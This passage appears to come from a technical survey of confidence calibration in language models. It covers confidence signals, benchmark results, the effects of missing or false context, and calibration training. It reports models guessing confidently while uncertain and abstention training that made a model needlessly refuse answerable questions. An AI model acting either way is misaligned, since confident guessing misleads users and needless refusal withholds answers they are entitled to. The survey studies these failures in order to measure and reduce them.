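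Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make the probability of the final answer misleadingly high. Once a model has concluded in its reasoning that the customer lost the card on 3 March, the probability that it repeats "3 March" as the final answer is close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

### Stated confidence

The easiest confidence score to get from any model is a number it gives on request. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks each model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 in the same response. This adds only a few tokens and works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. However, the number is also generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

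### Ten sampled answers

Most models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the agent asks for the date ten times:

| Answer | Times given | Date meant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 4 | 3 March |
| March 3rd | 2 | 3 March |
| 5 March | 3 | 5 March |
| 12 March | 1 | 12 March |

Sampling agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. It is 0.4 if the wording must match and 0.6 if only the date must match.

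Response entropy uses the whole spread of answers, not just the leading one. For the four wordings it is

−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits.

Entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning before doing the same calculation. The three dates have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives about 1.30 bits. The other 0.55 bits came from the two ways of writing 3 March, not from doubt about the date. Lin and colleagues credit the method to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). Simple software can group dates, but for full sentences a second model usually has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

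Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model would choose 3 March 60% of the time in the long run, the share of ten samples that choose it has a standard error of about 0.15. Converting an entropy of 1.30 bits into a probability requires a record of past outcomes, as does converting a points score.

The main weakness of these methods is that they measure only consistency, and more samples don't fix that. If the letter is handwritten and the model always misreads an 8 as a 3, all ten answers will agree on the wrong number and the entropy will be zero.

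### Probes of internal states

While a model processes a question, it computes thousands of numbers at each layer, called its internal states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these states as input and predicts whether the model's answer will be right. To build one, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the internal states and whether each answer was right, and trains the classifier on these records.

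*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, could produce a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy. The model's stated confidence corresponded to a different weighted sum. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would give a similar value. The activations therefore seem to contain useful information about the model's accuracy that isn't reflected in its stated confidence.

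The same paper used this result to correct the model's stated confidence. Its method reads the accuracy estimate, then shifts the model's internal states so that the stated confidence matches it. This lowered calibration error in every model tested, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost |
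|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favours this wording | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes on request | Text only | A few tokens |
| Sampling agreement | How often repeated answers match the commonest one | Text only | Several full answers |
| Response entropy | How widely repeated answers are spread | Text only | Several full answers |
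| Entropy over meanings | The same spread, ignoring wording | Text only | Several full answers, plus comparing them |
| Probe | How likely the answer is to be right, judged from internal states | Internal states | Questions with known answers for training, then almost none |

### Results up to 2023

The modern study of overconfidence began with image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, because their confidence was well above their accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted to past outcomes. With two possible answers, a confidence of 0.98 corresponds to log-odds of 3.89. Dividing by 2 gives 1.95, which lowers the confidence to about 0.875 without changing the chosen answer.

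Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave the token "True" as its confidence.

In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic questions, and these confidence estimates stayed moderately well calibrated on new types of question. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues reported that year that stated confidence was usually too high, although it improved in more capable models.

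### Stated confidence in recent models

ConfidenceBench tests 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Fifty questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty need precise calculation, and fifty ask for an exact word from a well-known text. The last fifty ask for facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

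| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with confidence 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing at random and reporting the true 0.25 chance of being correct. The larger model of each generation did better than the smaller one, but newer models were not always better than older ones. All 15 were behind the best models of late 2026.

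The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equally informative confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. A constant confidence of 0.827 would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143, and Gemini's varied confidence improved on that by only 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time. A constant 0.705 would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's varied confidence improved on that by 0.103. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did, although their Brier scores were nearly the same.

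Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored 0.25 if it had stated a confidence of 0.5 every time. Nearly all of its stated confidences were either near 0.25 or above 0.80. It was severely overconfident on the questions about physical situations and exact words.

Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the best models generally gave a confidence of 0.25 but were right more often than that. Even with no information about the kiosk, a model may guess its colour better than chance because some colours are more common. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence, which is true when an unnecessary check does less harm than a mistake.

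Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that output near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The entropy of these models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does, so a developer running a small open-weight model should probably start with entropy.

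### What preference training does

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, so it favours accurate probabilities. Developers then train the model to produce answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. This later training does not reward accurate probabilities.

Suppose one answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has a 0.4 chance. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time and earns more reward. Training therefore pushes the token probability of that answer towards 1, which also raises sampling agreement, but the answer's chance of being right remains 0.6.

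OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows such a change. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the ECE of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 before the later training to 0.074 after it. The model produces its stated confidence separately, so the later training doesn't necessarily make that worse too. This may be why Katherine Tian and colleagues found stated confidence a better guide than token probabilities for chat models.

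### What longer reasoning does

Extra reasoning often makes answers more accurate, but studies disagree about its effect on calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict how confident experts were in scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, its average estimate was 6 percentage points too high without reasoning and 21.3 points too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a dataset from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, its average estimate was 15.6 points too high without reasoning and 35.6 points too high with a budget of 320 tokens.

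These are large changes, but the test compared the model's estimates with the experts' confidence. It did not measure whether the model's confidence in its own answers matched their accuracy. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that more reasoning could raise confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. Its evidence comes from small models and questions designed to trap them, and the paper does not present the effect as a general law.

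*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks became more complex, models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even though they found a much smaller share of the solutions, while models that reasoned at length appropriately became less confident. Further reasoning on such a task can turn up a missed solution, which is a good reason to doubt that the first list was complete.

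The GPT-5 results in ConfidenceBench fall between these findings. The model's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning to 0.117 with standard reasoning, but high reasoning gave no further gain. Extra reasoning can also improve accuracy, so the better score doesn't prove that calibration improved.

Asking a model to criticise its own reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that doing so improved calibration in some reasoning models but made Claude more overconfident. Developers therefore need to recheck calibration whenever they change how much a model reasons.

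### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests encourage models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. A model trained or selected to do well on such tests can be expected to answer every question, even when its confidence is low.

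Their proposed fix is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, and an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so a model that can estimate its own accuracy should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from test scoring rather than from models' poor estimates of their own accuracy. A test with one threshold also measures only whether a model's confidence is on the correct side of it, so a model that estimates 0.99 when p is 0.80 would lose no points at t = 0.75.

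### Rates of guessing in autumn 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a factual quiz that penalises wrong answers. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
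| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The company published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October. A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

The hallucination rate measures willingness to answer, not calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and has a confidence of 0.5 on another 50 and gets 25 right. If it answers everything, all 30 of its failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declines the harder 50 questions, it gives 5 wrong answers and 50 abstentions, so its rate is 5/55, or about 9%. Its confidence in each answer is the same in both cases. The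 rate alone therefore can't establish overconfidence, though The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* treats an earlier Google model's 88% rate as a sign of it.

The quiz's main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, 54 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, while Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. A larger share of the answers Carbon gave were therefore right, even though it got fewer questions right overall.

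A model can also get more questions right and still have a higher hallucination rate. On an earlier version of the quiz, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of questions, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Given how the rate is defined, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions. The main score therefore stayed level, as it would if the newer model had made a few extra guesses with even odds of being right.

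The rate can fall sharply without a comparable gain in knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest improvement in accuracy.

OpenAI reported a much lower "hallucination rate" for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the company's launch page first gave the rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. The large gap between these figures and 51% suggests that the two companies were measuring different things under the same name.

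### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Developers can put confidence into the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model state a confidence q with each answer. The reward was

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy and the second subtracts the Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.7 − 0.30 = 0.40. In general, stating a confidence of p in an answer that has probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

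Damani and colleagues tested the method on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for right answers, and accuracy was about the same. The calibration error was higher on kinds of questions the model had not trained on.

This kind of training can stall if the model starts with too narrow a range of confidence, because reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that the model states. If it states 0.95 almost every time, it will rarely state 0.40 on a hard question, even where 0.40 would receive a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses this problem and proposes CalibSFT, which first trains the model on examples that reshape its range of stated confidence and then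 applies the reward.

Another approach is to train the model to state its sampling agreement, which would provide the information from many samples while generating only one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. The version specified in advance failed, and the version that worked was developed after the results were known, so it needs a new test. Even if the training fully succeeded, it would keep the weakness of sampling agreement, because a model that makes the same mistake every time would learn to state high confidence in it.

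## Language-model confidence when context is removed or corrupted

Researchers test how confidence responds to missing information by taking questions with known answers, removing or replacing part of the input, and checking whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does. The amount removed doesn't reliably show how far confidence should fall, because a model that can answer just as accurately without a passage should stay as confident when the passage is removed. Some researchers still expect confidence to fall in line with the amount removed, so they report overconfidence where there is little or none.

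### Passages cut short

Van Buuren used SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short phrases from an accompanying paragraph, to test the criterion that uncertainty should grow with missing information. The test used 400 paragraphs with one question each. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini received the whole paragraph, its first 50%, 30% or 10%, or none of it, and answered each version ten times in one to three words.

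Most of the questions fell into three groups:

| Group | Questions | Answers without the paragraph | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 54 | Always right | Which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? |
| Biased | 41 | Always the same wrong answer | What does AFC stand for? |
| Uncertain | 175 | Varied | What was the theme of Super Bowl 50? |

The model answered all of these questions correctly when it had the paragraph. Without it, the model took AFC to mean the Asian Football Confederation instead of the American Football Conference, a reasonable reading of the question that the paragraph would have ruled out.

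Neither sampling agreement nor response entropy can separate the biased questions from the memorised ones, because in both groups all ten answers match and the entropy is zero. The model was right on 54 of the 95 questions in the two groups, so a unanimous answer given without the paragraph should have had a confidence of about 0.57, rather than the 1 that sampling agreement gives it.

The main result comes from 148 questions that depended heavily on the paragraph. Accuracy and sampling agreement both started at 1 on these questions. Without the paragraph, accuracy fell to 0.05 but agreement fell only to 0.52, about half as much as it should have fallen to match accuracy. Agreement therefore partly reflected the missing information, although Van Buuren concludes that it fails to do so.

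Part of that fall comes from how van Buuren chose the 148 questions. A question qualified only if its ten answers were identical with the paragraph and had an entropy of at least 0.5 (using natural logarithms) without it. If more than eight of the ten answers match, the entropy is below 0.5, so agreement had to fall to 0.8 or lower on every question.

By contrast, the sampling settings raised agreement. Van Buuren sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours more likely words. At that setting, two one-word answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are sampled with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36.

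Entropy predicted accuracy slightly better than agreement did. With half of each paragraph present, entropy accounted for 24.3% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, and agreement for 18.6%. Entropy did better in all six comparisons, and its lead ranged from 3.7 percentage points to the 5.7 points seen here. Both measures left most of the variation unexplained.

The experiment covers one small model, short factual answers and one kind of removal. Cutting text from the end of a paragraph removes the answer to some questions, but may remove only irrelevant text for questions answered in the first sentence. The averages for shortened paragraphs combine both kinds of question.

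### Fewer frames from a video

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model first saw 15 to 18 frames from each video, then only 6. Its error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, and its average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804.

When the number of frames fell by two thirds, confidence fell by about 3% and accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. The calibration gap grew only from about 0.07 to 0.08. Ortiz calls the small drop in confidence overconfidence, but accuracy fell too little to justify a much larger one.

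The effect on decisions was also close to ideal. An agent that acted only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.71 would have been wrong 9.4% of the time with all the frames and 9.3% with six. With six frames it would have acted on 54% of the questions instead of 64%, and an agent should act less often when the evidence is weaker.

Token probabilities changed less. In a separate run, the model answered with a single letter. When it received six frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability it assigned to its chosen letter fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

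### Questions that need several facts

Some questions need several pieces of evidence, and the last piece can matter much more than the others. Suppose the question is who was mayor of the city where the writer of a certain novel was born. One paragraph names the writer, a second gives the birthplace and a third names the mayor. A model with only the first two has most of the evidence but still can't answer.

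In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested models on questions like this. They asked each model whether to answer now or seek more information, and used the probability it gave to "answer" as its confidence. They then compared that confidence with how often the model was right in ten attempts.

With only the first two of the three useful paragraphs, an untrained model had a confidence of 0.71 but a success rate of 0.06. Its confidence rose with each useful paragraph, although its success rate stayed near zero until it had all three. Input length can't explain this, because Li and colleagues replaced each missing paragraph with an unhelpful one. The model's confidence reflected how much of the useful information it had, when it should have reflected whether it had enough to succeed.

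The same problem appears in a medical case about a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that only a biopsy can confirm. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after training with Li and colleagues' method, which is described below.

| Evidence shown | Right answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
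| History and examination | 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Confidence also responded too weakly in larger models. Li and colleagues compared versions of the same question with more and less evidence, and found that changes in confidence correlated with changes in accuracy at 0.43 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.27 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both models are much newer than gpt-4o-mini, so the problem is not limited to old models.

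### Warnings and deleted options

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) added warnings of increasing strength to 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The mildest warning said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis, and asked for a cautious answer.

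| Model | Accuracy, no warning | Confidence, no warning | Accuracy, strongest warning | Confidence, strongest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.828 | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.798 |
| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.909 | 0.804 | 0.895 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.498 | 0.987 | 0.496 | 0.971 |

The warnings were false because Tahermazandarani and colleagues had removed nothing from the questions. Accuracy held steady, so a calibrated model's confidence should have too, although the researchers conclude that the models failed to account for the uncertainty. If GPT-5 had lowered its confidence to 0.60, it would have been badly underconfident.

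Some models in the experiment were overconfident even with complete questions. Mistral-7B was almost certain of every answer, but only half were correct. The strongest warning reduced GPT-4o's overconfidence slightly, from about 0.12 with no warning to 0.09.

In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." They counted this as the correct choice and any other as a hallucination. GPT-4o chose it 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2%.

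Replacing the correct option with "insufficient information" tested whether a model notices that the right answer isn't listed, which is different from noticing missing evidence, because the description of the case was still complete. Suppose a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and the options are A, D, K and "insufficient information". Someone who knows the answer is vitamin C has all the information needed, so the last option is also false. "None of the above" would have been a fairer replacement.

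The confidence scores are more informative than the choices. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 0.809 with all the options present to 0.691 without the correct one, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.909 to 0.863. GPT-5 gave wrong answers with confidence above 0.8 on 18.6% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so on 42.8%. An agent that acted only on answers with confidence above 0.8 would have made fewer mistakes with GPT-5, although GPT-5 chose the "insufficient" option half as often as GPT-4o.

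The figures for LLaMA-3-8B contain an error. Its rate of confident wrong answers is 82.8%, but its hallucination rate, which should include all of those answers, is 79.8%. The hallucination and abstention rates should add to 100% but come to 95.4%, leaving about 23 of the 500 answers unaccounted for.

### Irrelevant and false passages

Many agents search for documents and give the results to a language model, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When the search misses a useful document, the model usually gets an unhelpful or incorrect one instead.

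Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied confidence in four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a passage containing the answer to a question, either alone or with two unhelpful passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The unhelpful passages were irrelevant, related to the question but without the answer, or false. In another test, the model got no useful passage. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average results on four sets of questions. The ranges cover results with the useful passage in different positions.

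| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Useful passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Useful passage and two related ones | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| Useful passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| Useful passage and two false ones | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| Only related passages | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Only irrelevant passages | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| Only false passages | 0.777 | 0.416 |

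Adding irrelevant or related passages to the useful one raised the models' average confidence. This is a clear failure, since an irrelevant passage gives no reason to be more confident. Calibration also got worse, so the models were not just correcting earlier underconfidence.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) points to a similar effect. A model rated its confidence in a partial solution with and without added context, and its ratings were lower on average without it. The solution was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the surrounding text.

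False passages did more damage because accuracy fell while confidence stayed about the same. In one example, Llama was asked for the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. The true passage gave Rigel VII, and two false ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama identified the conflict but chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. If it had no other information and no reason to trust one passage over another, its confidence should have been about one third.

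### What a contradiction should do to confidence

Two proposals conflict on how contradictory passages should affect a model's confidence. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) proposes that if a model keeps its answer after reading a passage, its uncertainty should fall when the passage supports the answer and rise when the passage contradicts it. Liu and colleagues propose that a model should ignore contradictory passages and answer with the confidence it would have had without them.

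A simple calculation shows when each proposal works. Suppose a model is 80% sure from its training that a treaty dates from 1648 and not 1649, and that each document independently gives the right year 90% of the time. If a single document says 1649, the probability of 1648 becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The model should switch to 1649. If a second document says 1648, the two documents cancel out and the probability of 1648 returns to 0.80, as Liu and colleagues' rule requires. If a third document says 1649, the probability drops to 0.31 again. Their rule is right when conflicting documents are evenly balanced, but it discards useful evidence when most of them agree or when some sources are more reliable than others.

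### One useful document among many

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave models up to 20 documents per question. The useless documents resembled the question in wording or meaning but didn't contain the answer. A Llama model answered each English question 16 times, and a Qwen model did the same for Chinese questions. The table gives the Brier score when agreement among the 16 answers is used as the confidence, excluding questions that the models refused to answer.

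| Documents | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten useless | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One useful, nine useless | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| One useful, nineteen useless | 0.028 | 0.075 |

A single useful document improved the Brier score substantially, and adding ten useless ones hardly changed it. However, much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, which the Brier score rewards along with calibration.

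Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy helps separate the two effects. With no documents, it answered nearly every question and got 41% of its answers right. With ten useless documents, it answered 64% of the questions and got 17% of those right. With one useful document among ten, it answered every question and got 86% right. If these rates also apply to the table, always reporting the accuracy for each condition as the confidence would have given Brier scores of about 0.24, 0.14 and 0.12. Sampling agreement beat this constant confidence only when a useful document was present, and it did much worse with ten useless documents.

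The useless documents also made Qwen refuse 36% of the questions it should have been able to answer from its own knowledge. It refused none of these without documents. So the same documents made the model too cautious on some questions and overconfident on others.

These results also weaken the case for entropy. Zhou and colleagues converted entropy into a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the maximum possible for that number of different answers and subtracting the result from 1. For Llama with ten useless documents, this gave a Brier score of 0.305, worse than the 0.192 for agreement. The formula partly explains the poor result, since it gives a score of only 0.53 when nine out of ten answers match. A conversion fitted to past outcomes might have done better.

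### Training models to respond to the evidence

Li and colleagues' remedy, SuffiCE, trains a model on many versions of each question with different evidence missing. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its confidence. When a question needed three paragraphs and the model saw only the first two, training lowered its confidence from 0.71 to 0.16. Training only on complete evidence did worse on every measure.

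Across four models and three datasets, SuffiCE cut the Brier score by 20–60%. Li and colleagues measured the squared difference between confidence and the success rate over ten answers, so their scores are lower than ordinary Brier scores. A much simpler correction, rescaling the untrained confidence to fit past outcomes, achieved a large part of this reduction. For Kimi K2.6 on the three-paragraph questions, rescaling lowered the score from 0.184 to 0.142, and SuffiCE lowered it to 0.134.

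SuffiCE's main advantage is that it can change how answers rank by confidence, which rescaling can't. On hospital cases, it raised Kimi's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.844. The model that estimates confidence can also be separate from the one that answers. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict Kimi's success rate, and its Brier score was at least as good as that of Kimi trained to predict its own. This could help developers whose agents use a commercial model they can't retrain this way, although they would still need questions with known answers.

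Liu and colleagues trained their models to ignore irrelevant passages and to answer from memory if no passage helps or if passages conflict. Each model answered each training question 16 times. The researchers kept the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed these rules, then, for each question, chose the one whose stated confidence was closest to the outcome. They trained each model on about 2,000 of these chosen responses. The table gives the average ECE on four datasets.

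| Model | Untrained | Rules in the prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 |

Putting the rules in the prompt achieved about one third to two thirds of the improvement without any training. Even after training, all four models remained above 0.25, which Liu and colleagues call unsatisfactory. Llama's accuracy also fell by about 5 percentage points, while the other three models' accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points.

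The way Liu and colleagues selected responses may have limited the gains. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly has an 81% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. The selection method can then choose a lucky answer with high confidence, which trains the model to be confident on a question it usually gets wrong. When Liu and colleagues trained only on the answers and confidence scores, without the reasoning about passages, two models improved less and the other two got worse.

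Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen to say "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer. After this training, when Qwen was given ten useless documents, it refused 68% of the questions it should have been able to answer, up from 36%.

A second version included useless documents in the training examples and taught the model to refuse only if it didn't know the answer from memory. This lowered unnecessary refusals to 27% and raised the share of questions handled well, by a right answer or a justified refusal, from 29% to 62%. But when one of the ten documents was useful, that share fell from 86% to 79%, because the model refused some questions it could have answered from the document.

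Zhou and colleagues' best method for useless documents also checks how consistent the model's answers are without any documents. If they are consistent, the model probably doesn't need the documents to answer correctly. Adding this check raised the share handled well to 73%, although the test was idealised in that every document was useless.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes confidence in the training reward, much as Damani and colleagues did, but measures it by average token probability. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus half the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer scores about −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.05 at 0.3.

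The reward for "I don't know" depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If it answered six times, abstaining earns about 0.44 points when five of those answers were wrong and loses about 0.44 when five were right.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this training lowered LLaMA-3-8B's answer rate from 64% to 39%. The share of questions it answered correctly stayed at about 27%, while the share it answered incorrectly fell from 37% to 12%.

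The effect on calibration is harder to judge. Across two models and three datasets, the average ECE fell by 31%, from 0.349 to 0.242. But ECE covers only the questions a model answers, so the trained models may have lowered it partly by declining hard ones. Zhang and colleagues also used ordinary search results without deliberately removing evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence falls by the right amount when a useful document is missing.

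### Why false inputs are harder to correct for

Liu and colleagues' results for Llama allow a direct comparison between missing and false evidence. When Llama received only irrelevant passages, its confidence was far from its accuracy (ECE 0.273), but its AUROC was 0.738, slightly higher than with the useful passage alone. The scores still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a developer could bring them closer to accuracy by fitting a correction to past cases with missing evidence.

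With only false passages, the ECE was 0.777 and the AUROC was 0.416, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Rescaling the scores can't fix that because it leaves their order unchanged. Repeated sampling is unlikely to help either, because a false document gives the model the same wrong answer to copy every time. When the model has no evidence, by contrast, its guesses often vary, as they did for 175 of van Buuren's 400 questions.

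The result for false passages comes from a small, older model that was given false passages with every question. Most agents will encounter them much less often. If 1% of an agent's documents are false, the agent believes all of them, and each decision depends on one document, its accuracy falls by at most about one percentage point. Its average confidence should fall by the same amount, although it will still be confidently wrong in the affected cases.

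The payment agent faces the same problem if fraudsters learn to imitate a customer's device. Suppose 40 of the 83 frauds that failed the device check in the earlier example now pass it. The number of matches rises from 850 to 890, while the number of legitimate ones stays at 833, so the right confidence after a match drops from 0.98 to about 0.94. The agent can learn this lower average from past outcomes, but to find the 40 frauds, it needs evidence that the fraudsters haven't copied.

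## Whether a model can tell that it has too little to go on

A model is unlikely to notice that a convincing document is false, but it can sometimes work out that it lacks a fact it needs. For problems made up of variables and rules that connect them, *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) defines the inputs as sufficient if the known values and the rules together determine the value the question asks for. If they don't, the agent should ask for the smallest set of further values that would determine it.

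*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of working out how many slices of a pizza remain after Jenny gives a third of it to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The answer is 3 if the pizza had 12 slices and 8 if it had 24, so the agent needs to ask how many slices there were at the start.

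Three cases show how sufficiency differs from completeness and confidence:

| Case | Completeness | Sufficient? | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pizza problem, without the number of slices | 3/4 | No | The chance that the assumed number is right |
| A $12,000 payment with only the amount known, when the rules decline anything above $10,000 | 1/5 | Yes | 1 |
| A Super Bowl question without its paragraph, which the model always answers correctly from memory | 0 | No | Close to 1 |

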